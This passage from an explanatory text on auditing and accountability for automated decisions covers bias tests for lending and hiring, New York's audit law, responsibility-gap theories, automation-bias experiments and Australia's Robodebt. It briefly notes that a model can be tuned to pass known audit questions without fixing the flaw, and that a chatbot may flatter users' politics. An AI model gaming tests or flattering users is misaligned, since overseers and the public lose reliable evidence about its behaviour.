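The method uses two tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. To make a commitment, the bank feeds its rule into a mathematical function that produces a short code, then publishes the code. Nobody can work out the rule from the code, and the bank can't later produce a different rule that matches it. A zero-knowledge proof lets the bank convince anyone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

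A bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its loan formula and pass mark, which fixes them without revealing them. When it decides a case, it commits to the applicant's file in the same way, announces the result and supplies a proof that the committed formula and pass mark, applied to the committed file, produce that result. The applicant can check that the file contains her real income and debts. If the case goes to court, a judge can order the bank to reveal what it committed to. Where chance plays a part, as in the American visa lottery, the operator can also commit to its random numbers, so that it can't redraw them to favor someone.

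This proves what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, which means that the bank fixed one rule in advance and applied it to everybody. A rule that deducted 20 points for an old address in a poor district would pass. The bank could also prove that its rule never uses race, but that was true in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage case and did not help the black applicants. Computing power is a further limit, because a proof about a large neural network takes far more computing than the decision itself, although a proof about a short formula takes little.

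### Who audits, and what they can see

A bank's own staff can audit a model before launch and see everything, but the bank can ignore or suppress the result. An outside firm is less tied to the bank, although the bank chooses it, pays it and may set the scope of the audit. Regulators, academics and journalists do not depend on the bank for income, but they usually see the least unless the law gives them access. An auditor can be called "independent" and still be paid by the organization it audits. For example, New York's law on hiring software requires an independent auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but the employer hires and pays that auditor.

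Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort audits by what the auditor can examine.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | The system's outputs for inputs she chooses | That a fault exists, if one of her inputs triggers it | Whether inputs she never tried trigger others |
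| Grey box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each output | How close a decision was to going the other way | Most of what happens inside |
| White box | The whole model, including the ability to retrain a copy | Which internal features affect a decision; harmful abilities that ordinary use does not reveal | A full account of a large model, which current methods can't give |
| Outside the box | Code, training data, documents, the developer's own test results | Where a fault came from and whether the developer knew | How the model treats a case nobody has run |

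Black-box tests can also mislead, because a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues illustrate the advantage of looking inside the model with the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. An outside tester can only collect conversations and look for flattery. If an auditor with full access finds no trace in the model's internal numbers of whether the user is conservative or liberal, she has much better evidence that the model isn't adapting to the user's politics.

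That argument is weaker for loans. A model that uses addresses will almost certainly contain traces of race, because the two are correlated, but finding those traces would not show that race or its proxies changed any decision. Much of Casper and colleagues' evidence also concerns large language and image models, which can receive an endless variety of inputs. An auditor of a credit model with ten inputs can test a large share of the realistic combinations from outside, and she may need little else if she also has the training data and design documents.

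Companies resist deeper access partly because they fear leaks. Google, lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, asserted that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Reading code rarely reveals what a learned model will do, so Google was partly right, but that doesn't justify withholding the model or the data. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests remotely on the company's servers, or on its premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Financial auditors already see confidential accounts under contracts and professional rules. An auditor's report should state what access she had, because "no bias found" means little if she could only submit a few hundred test files.

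### A test for unequal approval rates

Suppose that an auditor of the mortgage lender draws 100 recent applications from white applicants and 100 from black applicants. The bank approved 60 of the first group and 36 of the second. Dividing the lower approval rate by the higher gives the impact ratio:

0.36 ÷ 0.60 = 0.6

American employment regulators have long used a "four-fifths rule", which generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This lender's ratio is well below that. However, the rule comes from hiring, not lending, and the federal agency that uses it calls it "merely a rule of thumb". Its future is also uncertain. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement based on unequal outcomes contradicts the employment discrimination statute.

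The ratio ignores the size of the sample, so the auditor also asks how often chance alone would produce such a gap. Overall the bank approved 96 of 200 applicants, or 48%. If both groups really had that same chance of approval, the typical random variation in the difference between them would be

√(0.48 × 0.52 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.071

The actual difference is 0.24, about 3.4 times the standard error of 0.071. This ratio is the z-score. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in fewer than 1 in 1,000 samples.

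The two measures can disagree. If a lender approves six of ten applicants in one group and four of ten in another, the ratio is 0.67, which breaks the four-fifths rule, but the z-score is 0.9, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 applicants in each group and approval rates of 60% and 57%, the ratio is 0.95 and the z-score is 4.3. The lender satisfies the rule even though the gap is almost certainly real and amounts to 300 people. The result also depends on whether the ratio compares approvals or refusals. A bank that approves 95% of one group and 85% of another passes with a ratio of 0.89, although it refuses the second group three times as often as the first.

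An auditor can't tell from the gap alone what caused it, even if the gap is large and reliable. The bank might refuse everyone with high debts and approve 80% of the other applicants. If 75 of the white applicants and 45 of the black applicants had low debts, this policy would produce exactly 60 and 36 approvals, and white and black applicants with similar debts would have been approved at the same rate. The auditor would then have to ask whether the debt rule predicts repayment and whether a different rule would predict it as well with a smaller gap.

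### Paired applications

An auditor can test whether a detail matters by submitting two copies of a file that differ only in that detail. The auditor has to choose the detail carefully. The mortgage model never sees race, so changing an applicant's race would never change the answer, and the bank could truthfully advertise a perfect score even if the model put applicants of some races at a disadvantage.

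Suppose the auditor instead takes the 100 files from black applicants and replaces every old address in a poor district with one in a prosperous district. On the rerun, 22 refusals become approvals, two approvals become refusals and 76 decisions stay the same. If the address made no difference beyond chance, changes in the two directions would be about equally common. The test for this uses only the files that changed:

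(22 − 2) ÷ √(22 + 2) ≈ 4.1

Approvals rise from 36 to 56, so old addresses account for most of the gap of 24. The group comparison shows that black applicants received fewer approvals, but not which of the 64 refused applicants were affected. The paired test identifies 22 whom the bank would have approved at a different old address, so the bank can reopen their cases first.

The auditor still doesn't know why the model penalises those addresses. The model may reproduce the decisions of loan officers who avoided the districts. People there may have defaulted more often because earlier lenders charged them more, or someone may have mislabelled the data. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and the auditor can tell them apart only by examining the training data and design records. Deleting addresses may not be enough, since the retrained model can infer similar information from other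 inputs. The bank therefore has to repeat both tests on the repaired model.

In 2024 Donald Bowen and colleagues ran paired tests on several language models, giving them real American mortgage applications in which they varied the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended refusing black applicants more often than otherwise identical white ones. Instructing the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and narrowed the gap in interest rates.

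In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that such instructions worked in simple hiring tests but failed once they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, this time in favour of black and female candidates, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. Editing the models' internal representations of race and sex reduced the difference to below 2.5% in every case, but this requires white-box access. The models in both studies are now out of date. Because the studies found bias in opposite directions, there is good reason to test the exact model, instructions and task that a bank or employer uses. A finding of no bias in another setting may not carry over.

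### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer may use certain automated tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Auditors report impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

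Audits were hard to find. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had posted a report.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of people. The law can therefore cover one company but not another that uses the same software, and each company decides for itself whether it is covered. Of the 26 employers who answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no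 audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply to it, or is ignoring the law.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, and a discrimination suit that cites a published ratio could cost much more. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But auditors told interviewers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published audits therefore probably show higher ratios than is typical.

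Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later gathered all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on the issue. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Because one audit may report a dozen or more ratios, some for very small groups, chance alone will produce a few low ones, so the 53% figure is less damning than it sounds.

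The quality of the evidence is a bigger worry. Some audits used invented test data. In one, the candidates' scores came from a random number generator, so they provided no information about the tool. Other audits pooled data from several employers, so a company could rely on an audit that included few or none of its own decisions. And 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants.

Missing data can matter enormously. If a group has s approvals among n applicants, and x more applicants did not state their race, the group's true approval rate could lie anywhere between

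s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

The extremes assume that all the unknown applicants belong to that group and that the tool rejected or approved every one. In the mortgage test, 50 such applicants would put the black approval rate between 24% (36 of 150) and 57% (86 of 150). With a white approval rate of 60%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.96. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the extreme assumption is unrealistic. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

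*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports on software that DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used to assign risk scores to students. The auditors used a tool that finds clusters of similar people with unusual results and needs no data on ethnicity. They published the work partly because many audit reports never become public, which leaves other auditors little to learn from.

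New York's measure also has a flaw. For software that scores candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked for Holistic AI, a company that sells such audits, argue in *Local Law 144* that this can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The ratio of the two shares is 1, which indicates parity, yet an employer who interviews only the top 20 will interview no women.

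### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, between July 2023 and June 2025 and judged it ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received very few. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer he was accusing.

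The agency had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Both reviews applied the same criterion to the same documents, so much of the difference must come from how carefully each side looked. The agency had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

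The agency agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It gave that response before its current commissioner, Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Levine had more money and staff, a new research and analytics division and a focus that included algorithmic decisions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. The city has also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

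Not all other lawmakers have copied New York's model. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that Connecticut's new law, which takes effect for hiring tools in October 2027, requires notices instead of bias audits, although courts may consider an employer's own bias tests when someone sues. New York's experience gives some reason to doubt audits that employers commission, scope and publish themselves. It provides much less evidence about audits with a public register, a minimum standard and inspectors who can demand records, because New York did not try them.

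### Standards for auditors

In most places, anyone can work as an AI auditor. American accountants who audit listed companies have to register with an oversight board, follow common standards and avoid conflicts of interest. AI auditors face no requirements as demanding. Gerchick and colleagues found one firm that graded tools as "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. They found no published audit in which the firm had failed a tool.

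ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025. It sets requirements for organisations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Certifiers must, for example, be impartial and use people with suitable knowledge of AI. IEEE trains assessors for its own certification programme. These measures make it harder for unqualified firms to issue certificates, but ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI rather than how any one system decides. A bank with a proper procedure for testing its models could earn the certificate while running a model with an impact ratio of 0.6, at least until the procedure catches the problem.

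### Checking without understanding

Outsiders can sometimes verify a result that nobody fully understands. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The publication Understanding AI reported this in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines long, so reading it at a line a second without sleep would take more than six months. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People had to confirm that the theorem in the file was the Riemann hypothesis, but they did not have to follow the argument.

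Some parts of a lending decision allow the same kind of check. A clerk can recompute a score, and Kroll and colleagues' proofs let outsiders confirm that a bank followed its rule without seeing the rule. It is harder to state what else the checker should confirm. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis asserts, but the Compas dispute was about which of two definitions of fairness to apply. There is also no record of whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A computer can verify that a score of 45 is below the threshold of 60, but the choice of 60 depends on how many defaults the bank will tolerate and how many creditworthy applicants it is willing to turn away.

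## How people are held accountable for AI decisions

An audit may show that a bank's model rejects applicants because of their old addresses, but it does not oblige anyone at the bank to explain why nobody noticed or to reopen the rejected applications. Accountability requires a person or organisation with a duty to answer for the model's decisions, and someone else with the right to demand an answer.

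### A duty to answer to someone

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a manager or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgment. The actor may then face consequences, ranging from a fine to a ruined reputation. If no consequences were possible, the actor would merely be offering information. Bovens still counts ombudsmen who have no power to punish as forums, because a parliament may act on their findings.

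By this definition, a bank that publishes a long report on its lending model is transparent but not accountable, because no specific person or body can question the bank. Consulting customers before the launch doesn't make it accountable either, since accountability concerns what the bank has already done.

Being accountable for a harm is different from causing it, deserving blame for it or having to pay for it. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over and kills a child. The driver caused the death but does not deserve blame. An insurer may be liable for compensation although it did not cause the death. The child's parents can still ask the driver what happened and whether he took care, and he would wrong them by replying that it had nothing to do with him. People can also be accountable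 for harm they did not cause, as when a head of lending answers to the board for a subordinate's mistake.

A company that calls its AI "accountable" should also say to whom, because an organisation can answer to some people and not to others. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) cites research which found that the World Bank is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, a commercial lender can be accountable to its shareholders, who question the default rate every quarter and can replace the directors, but not to the applicants it refuses, who can question nobody.

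Even a forum with real powers may not know whom to question. A mortgage model may involve a data supplier, a software firm, the committee that chose the pass mark and the loan officer who sent the letter. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways of dealing with it. A forum can hold to account the organisation, its most senior official, any member for what the group did, or each person for their own contribution. Judging each person's contribution is the fairest way to punish, but it requires records of who did what. Holding the organisation to account suits the applicant best, because she doesn't have to find out who wrote the code. The bank can then work out internally who was at fault.

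### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do. A person deserves blame only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently. With an ordinary machine, the operator learns from the manual how it will behave, and so takes over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may do things that neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted.

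One of Matthias's examples is a Mars vehicle that learns which kinds of ground are easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to do so. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle based its decision on experience it gathered on Mars. In another example, a program diagnoses lung cancer. Matthias rejects the suggestion that an expert should check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because the program is meant for places that have no senior pathologist. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

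In these examples, nobody could foresee the particular mistake, but the makers could foresee mistakes of that kind. The cancer program's developers deliberately accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers, and someone can ask them to defend that choice. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift that learns without advertising its dangers. His argument is also weaker for lending, where a bank can train a model, test it and then keep it fixed until the next version. If a bank instead lets its model learn from each day's cases, it has chosen to give up that control.

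*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that there are four responsibility gaps with different causes, and that some existed in large bureaucracies long before machine learning. The table applies the four gaps to loans and benefits.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone with enough knowledge and control to deserve blame | A supplier's data and a bank's retraining combine to produce a fault that neither could have foreseen |
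| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A loan officer can't tell an applicant why she followed the score |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain itself to a public forum | A benefits office buys a program from a company that keeps it secret from parliament |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, and the will to fulfil it | Developers watch the default rate and never ask who is being refused |

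Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against treating a remedy for one gap as a remedy for all four. A tool that explains decisions may help the loan officer, but it won't make the developers care about wrongful refusals. Stricter liability rules may get the applicant compensation but still leave her without an explanation.

Another reply is that someone can accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that a person of high military or political standing could sign a "blank check" for whatever autonomous weapons do, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. They argue only that the lack of a responsible person is not a decisive objection to such weapons, and do not endorse them. A bank could similarly name a director who answers for every decision its model makes. One objection is that such a person would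 be a volunteer scapegoat, since signing a paper does not make anyone guilty of something they could not prevent. This is a strong objection to punishing the director for an unforeseeable error, but a much weaker one to making her explain and correct it. The arrangement works only if she has the power to inspect the model and switch it off.

Some philosophers deny that there is a gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard rejects the assumption that the technology creates one. Kiener argues that there are too many responsible people rather than too few. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if she did everything right. After a fatal crash of a self-driving lorry, the answerable people could include the software engineers, the testers, the compliance officers, the designers of the warning display and the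 user. Kiener admits that most philosophers do not recognise this kind of responsibility, and that having so many answerable people is hard to deal with in practice. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher argues instead that such gaps are sometimes welcome.

Much of this disagreement is about blame. Matthias may be right that nobody deserves blame for some errors, but under Bovens's definition a forum can question people who aren't guilty of anything. An organisation that chose to use a model should be able to explain why it chose that model, how it tested it and what it did when complaints arrived. If it can't, neglect is a more likely cause than the nature of machine learning.

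### When the wrong person takes the blame

A forum that needs someone to blame for a failure may choose the operator closest to it, even if that person had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

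Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error. A presidential commission also found systemic faults, but wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects that this account left out the designers of the control room and the managers who had ignored clogged filters for weeks.

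She also discusses the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 as she walked a bicycle across an Arizona road. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone, so there was some basis for blaming her. But Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's own software was driving, and relied on one person to stay alert through uneventful hours.

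Officials may also shift blame to the system rather than overrule it, as in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example. Suppose an official thinks there is a 70% chance that the system is wrong about a claimant, and that wrongly overruling it would bring her three times as much blame as wrongly accepting its answer. Her expected blame is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for overruling and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for accepting, so she will accept the answer even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

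The two patterns can occur in the same office. Staff attribute decisions to the system in routine cases, and when a case becomes a scandal, managers point out that an employee approved it. An employer can reduce both risks by asking for a written reason whichever way the employee decides, and by giving her enough time to find one.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that explanations can also misdirect blame. People tend to blame agents that appear to act for reasons, so a program that gives reasons may receive blame that belongs to its developers. Explanations may also shift blame to the people the program makes decisions about. If a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with debts of £10,000 instead of £15,000, the refusal can seem like her own fault, although she had no say in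 the formula. Lima and colleagues add that organisations using a program may receive blame that belongs to its developers, because the organisations are closer to the harm.

Their paper supports its argument with earlier psychological research and does not test whether adding an explanation shifts blame. The research they cite found that people blame AI systems for harm even without explanations. An explanation can also give an applicant better grounds for blaming the bank, for example if she learns that her old address counted against her. The risk of blame shifting to the applicant is greatest when the explanation is all she gets. A letter that also names the person who approved the formula, and tells her how to challenge it, makes it harder to treat the refusal as her fault. The accountability principle in *Ethically Aligned Design* calls for a rationale from the system but does not call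 for naming a person.

### What a human reviewer adds

The usual way to keep people accountable for AI decisions is to have a person check them. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes this as the default in American policy on government AI, from the White House's framework to new state laws, but doubts that it preserves accountability.

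A reviewer may achieve little. Suppose a benefits office makes 1,000 decisions with a program that gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer reads every file, catches 40% of the errors and wrongly reverses 2% of the correct decisions. The reviewer fixes 20 errors but introduces 19, so 49 decisions are still wrong.

| | Before review | Changed by the reviewer | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 50 | 20 | 30 |
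| Correct decisions | 950 | 19 | 19 |
| Total | 1,000 | 39 | 49 |

The office has paid for 1,000 reviews and has one fewer error. Because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, even a small rate of mistaken reversals cancels out most of the corrections. If the reviewer wrongly reversed 3% of correct decisions, about 58 errors would remain, and the office would have fewer errors without her. The 19 people whose correct decisions she reversed now also have a grievance against her.

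She would leave fewer errors if she reviewed only the doubtful cases. Suppose the office can identify 100 such cases that contain 30 of the 50 errors. With the same skill, she would correct 12 of those errors and wrongly reverse one or two of the other 70 decisions, leaving about 39 errors in total with a tenth of the work. A reviewer who hears from the claimant may do even better, because the claimant can provide a missing payslip that reveals a mistake she could not find by rereading the file.

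### Experiments on people who check machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the other instruments contradicted, its users followed the instruction 65% of the time.

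Expertise helps people catch AI errors, but even experts miss many of them. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% and 46% correctly.

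People do not necessarily defer to machines more than to other people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) ran survey experiments in the Netherlands in which participants made a decision about teachers. Either an algorithm or a human expert gave them a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The 605 participants in the first study were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This is consistent with the cockpit experiment, which compared advice with no advice. People may give too much weight to advice, whoever provides it.

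The second study, with 904 participants, varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, there was no significant difference between predictions from an algorithm and those from an expert. This pattern, which the researchers call selective adherence, did not appear when they repeated the study with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits affair. In that affair, the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory risk model. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible, but nobody knows how long such alertness lasts.

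Dutch police officers in another experiment also used advice selectively. According to *'Just like I thought'*, they trusted and followed recommendations from a mock predictive policing system when these matched their professional judgment. Explanations had no effect on their trust. Officers like these might reject some of a system's mistaken recommendations, but they would also reject recommendations that could correct their own mistakes.

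Newer studies with language models have found much the same. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors had an average diagnostic score of 73%, against 85% for doctors who received error-free advice. In 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave reported experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles and could consult a chatbot. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no chatbot, those who had one were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.

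People who review AI hiring recommendations can adopt the system's bias. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates with advice from simulated AI systems. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. An employer that relied on these people to catch a biased program would have kept most of the bias, with human approval for the decisions.

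The design of the review task also affects whether people catch AI errors. In an experiment with 2,784 people, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) found that participants accepted more wrong AI suggestions when they had to correct each one they rejected. A loan officer who can approve a recommendation with one click but must write a page of reasons to overrule it has a similar incentive to approve. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

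All these experiments have limits. The tasks are short, few participants would have had to face the person affected, and researchers plant far more errors than a good system makes. But rare errors are probably harder to catch, because a reviewer who has seen 200 correct answers in a row has little reason to study the next one closely.

### Rules that rely on reviewers

Many governments nevertheless rely on human review. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green finds that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He also argues that the policies do harm, because they make flawed systems look safe and let agencies and suppliers avoid accountability by blaming the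 official who made the final decision.

Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, before they adopt it. The public or its representatives would then have to approve. Walter (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about European law, recommending human monitors only where they have proved effective at preventing harm in the specific case. A benefits office could apply this sensible test by slipping known errors into a reviewer's files and counting how many she finds. Public approval is a less certain safeguard because councillors, like reviewers, can approve a file without reading it, but it does identify people who can later be asked why they agreed.

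Human review can be worth having even when it does not reduce errors. A claimant may value a hearing for its own sake, and a reviewer can make an exception that the rules do not provide for. An office that offers review for these reasons should not present it as proof that its decisions are accurate.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on simple division and involved no machine learning. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings reported by people on benefits with their tax records. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total. If people did not supply payslips or other details, the software divided that total by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

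Take a woman who is unemployed for 13 fortnights and then earns A$2,000 in each of the next 13. Under a simplified benefit rule, she receives A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She claims only while she has no work, so every payment is correct. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software therefore reduces her entitlement by

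0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight

and over 13 fortnights it calculates a debt of A$5,850. She owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

Before the scheme, staff investigated such discrepancies themselves and could ask employers for records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes by finding payslips several years old. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Some employees recognised the error, as a good reviewer should. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department in 2017 to warn that the debts were wrong, but she had no power to stop them.

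Several forums could have stopped the scheme earlier. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging of this kind did not comply with the law. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, ruled in individual cases that an average did not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its practice. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not learn of them. In Bovens's terms, the tribunal was a forum that asked questions and passed judgment, but the department faced no consequences beyond each case.

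That changed in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was unlawful. In a class action settled in 2021, the court recorded that the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of that. The government repaid what it had collected, dropped the other debts and added A$112 million in compensation, an average of less than A$300 a person.

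A Royal Commission into Robodebt, a public inquiry with the power to compel witnesses, reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Two mothers had told the inquiry about sons who took their own lives after the government pursued them for debts. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet in 2015 and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding. Holmes also found that Kathryn Campbell, then head of the department, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. In a sealed chapter, Holmes recommended that other bodies consider action against named individuals.

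The consequences for individuals were slow and mostly mild. Campbell resigned from a later government post within weeks of the report. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times, but it could not punish those who had already left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate six people Holmes had referred to it. It reversed that decision in February 2025, after its inspector criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

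The organisation therefore answered for Robodebt much more fully than any person did, and taxpayers paid for it. The Dutch childcare benefits affair had a more dramatic political result. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte returned to office after the election.

The responsibility gap Matthias described did not excuse anyone in Australia, because the formula was readable, its mistakes were foreseeable, and officials had legal advice that described the problem. Better explanations of the software would have helped recipients contest their debts, but people inside the department already knew enough to stop using it.

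### Agents that act with little supervision

A human reviewer can read a single loan decision before it takes effect, but few people will check every step when an AI agent carries out a long series of actions, such as searching records, sending messages and issuing refunds. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of the company's coding agent let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they were still paying attention, but they had moved from approving each action to watching for problems.

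That can be a reasonable way to supervise software, where a programmer can usually undo a bad change, but it is riskier for decisions about people. If an agent handles 200 cases a day and each has a 0.5% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one error that day is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A supervisor who sees only the daily totals may not learn of an error until someone complains.

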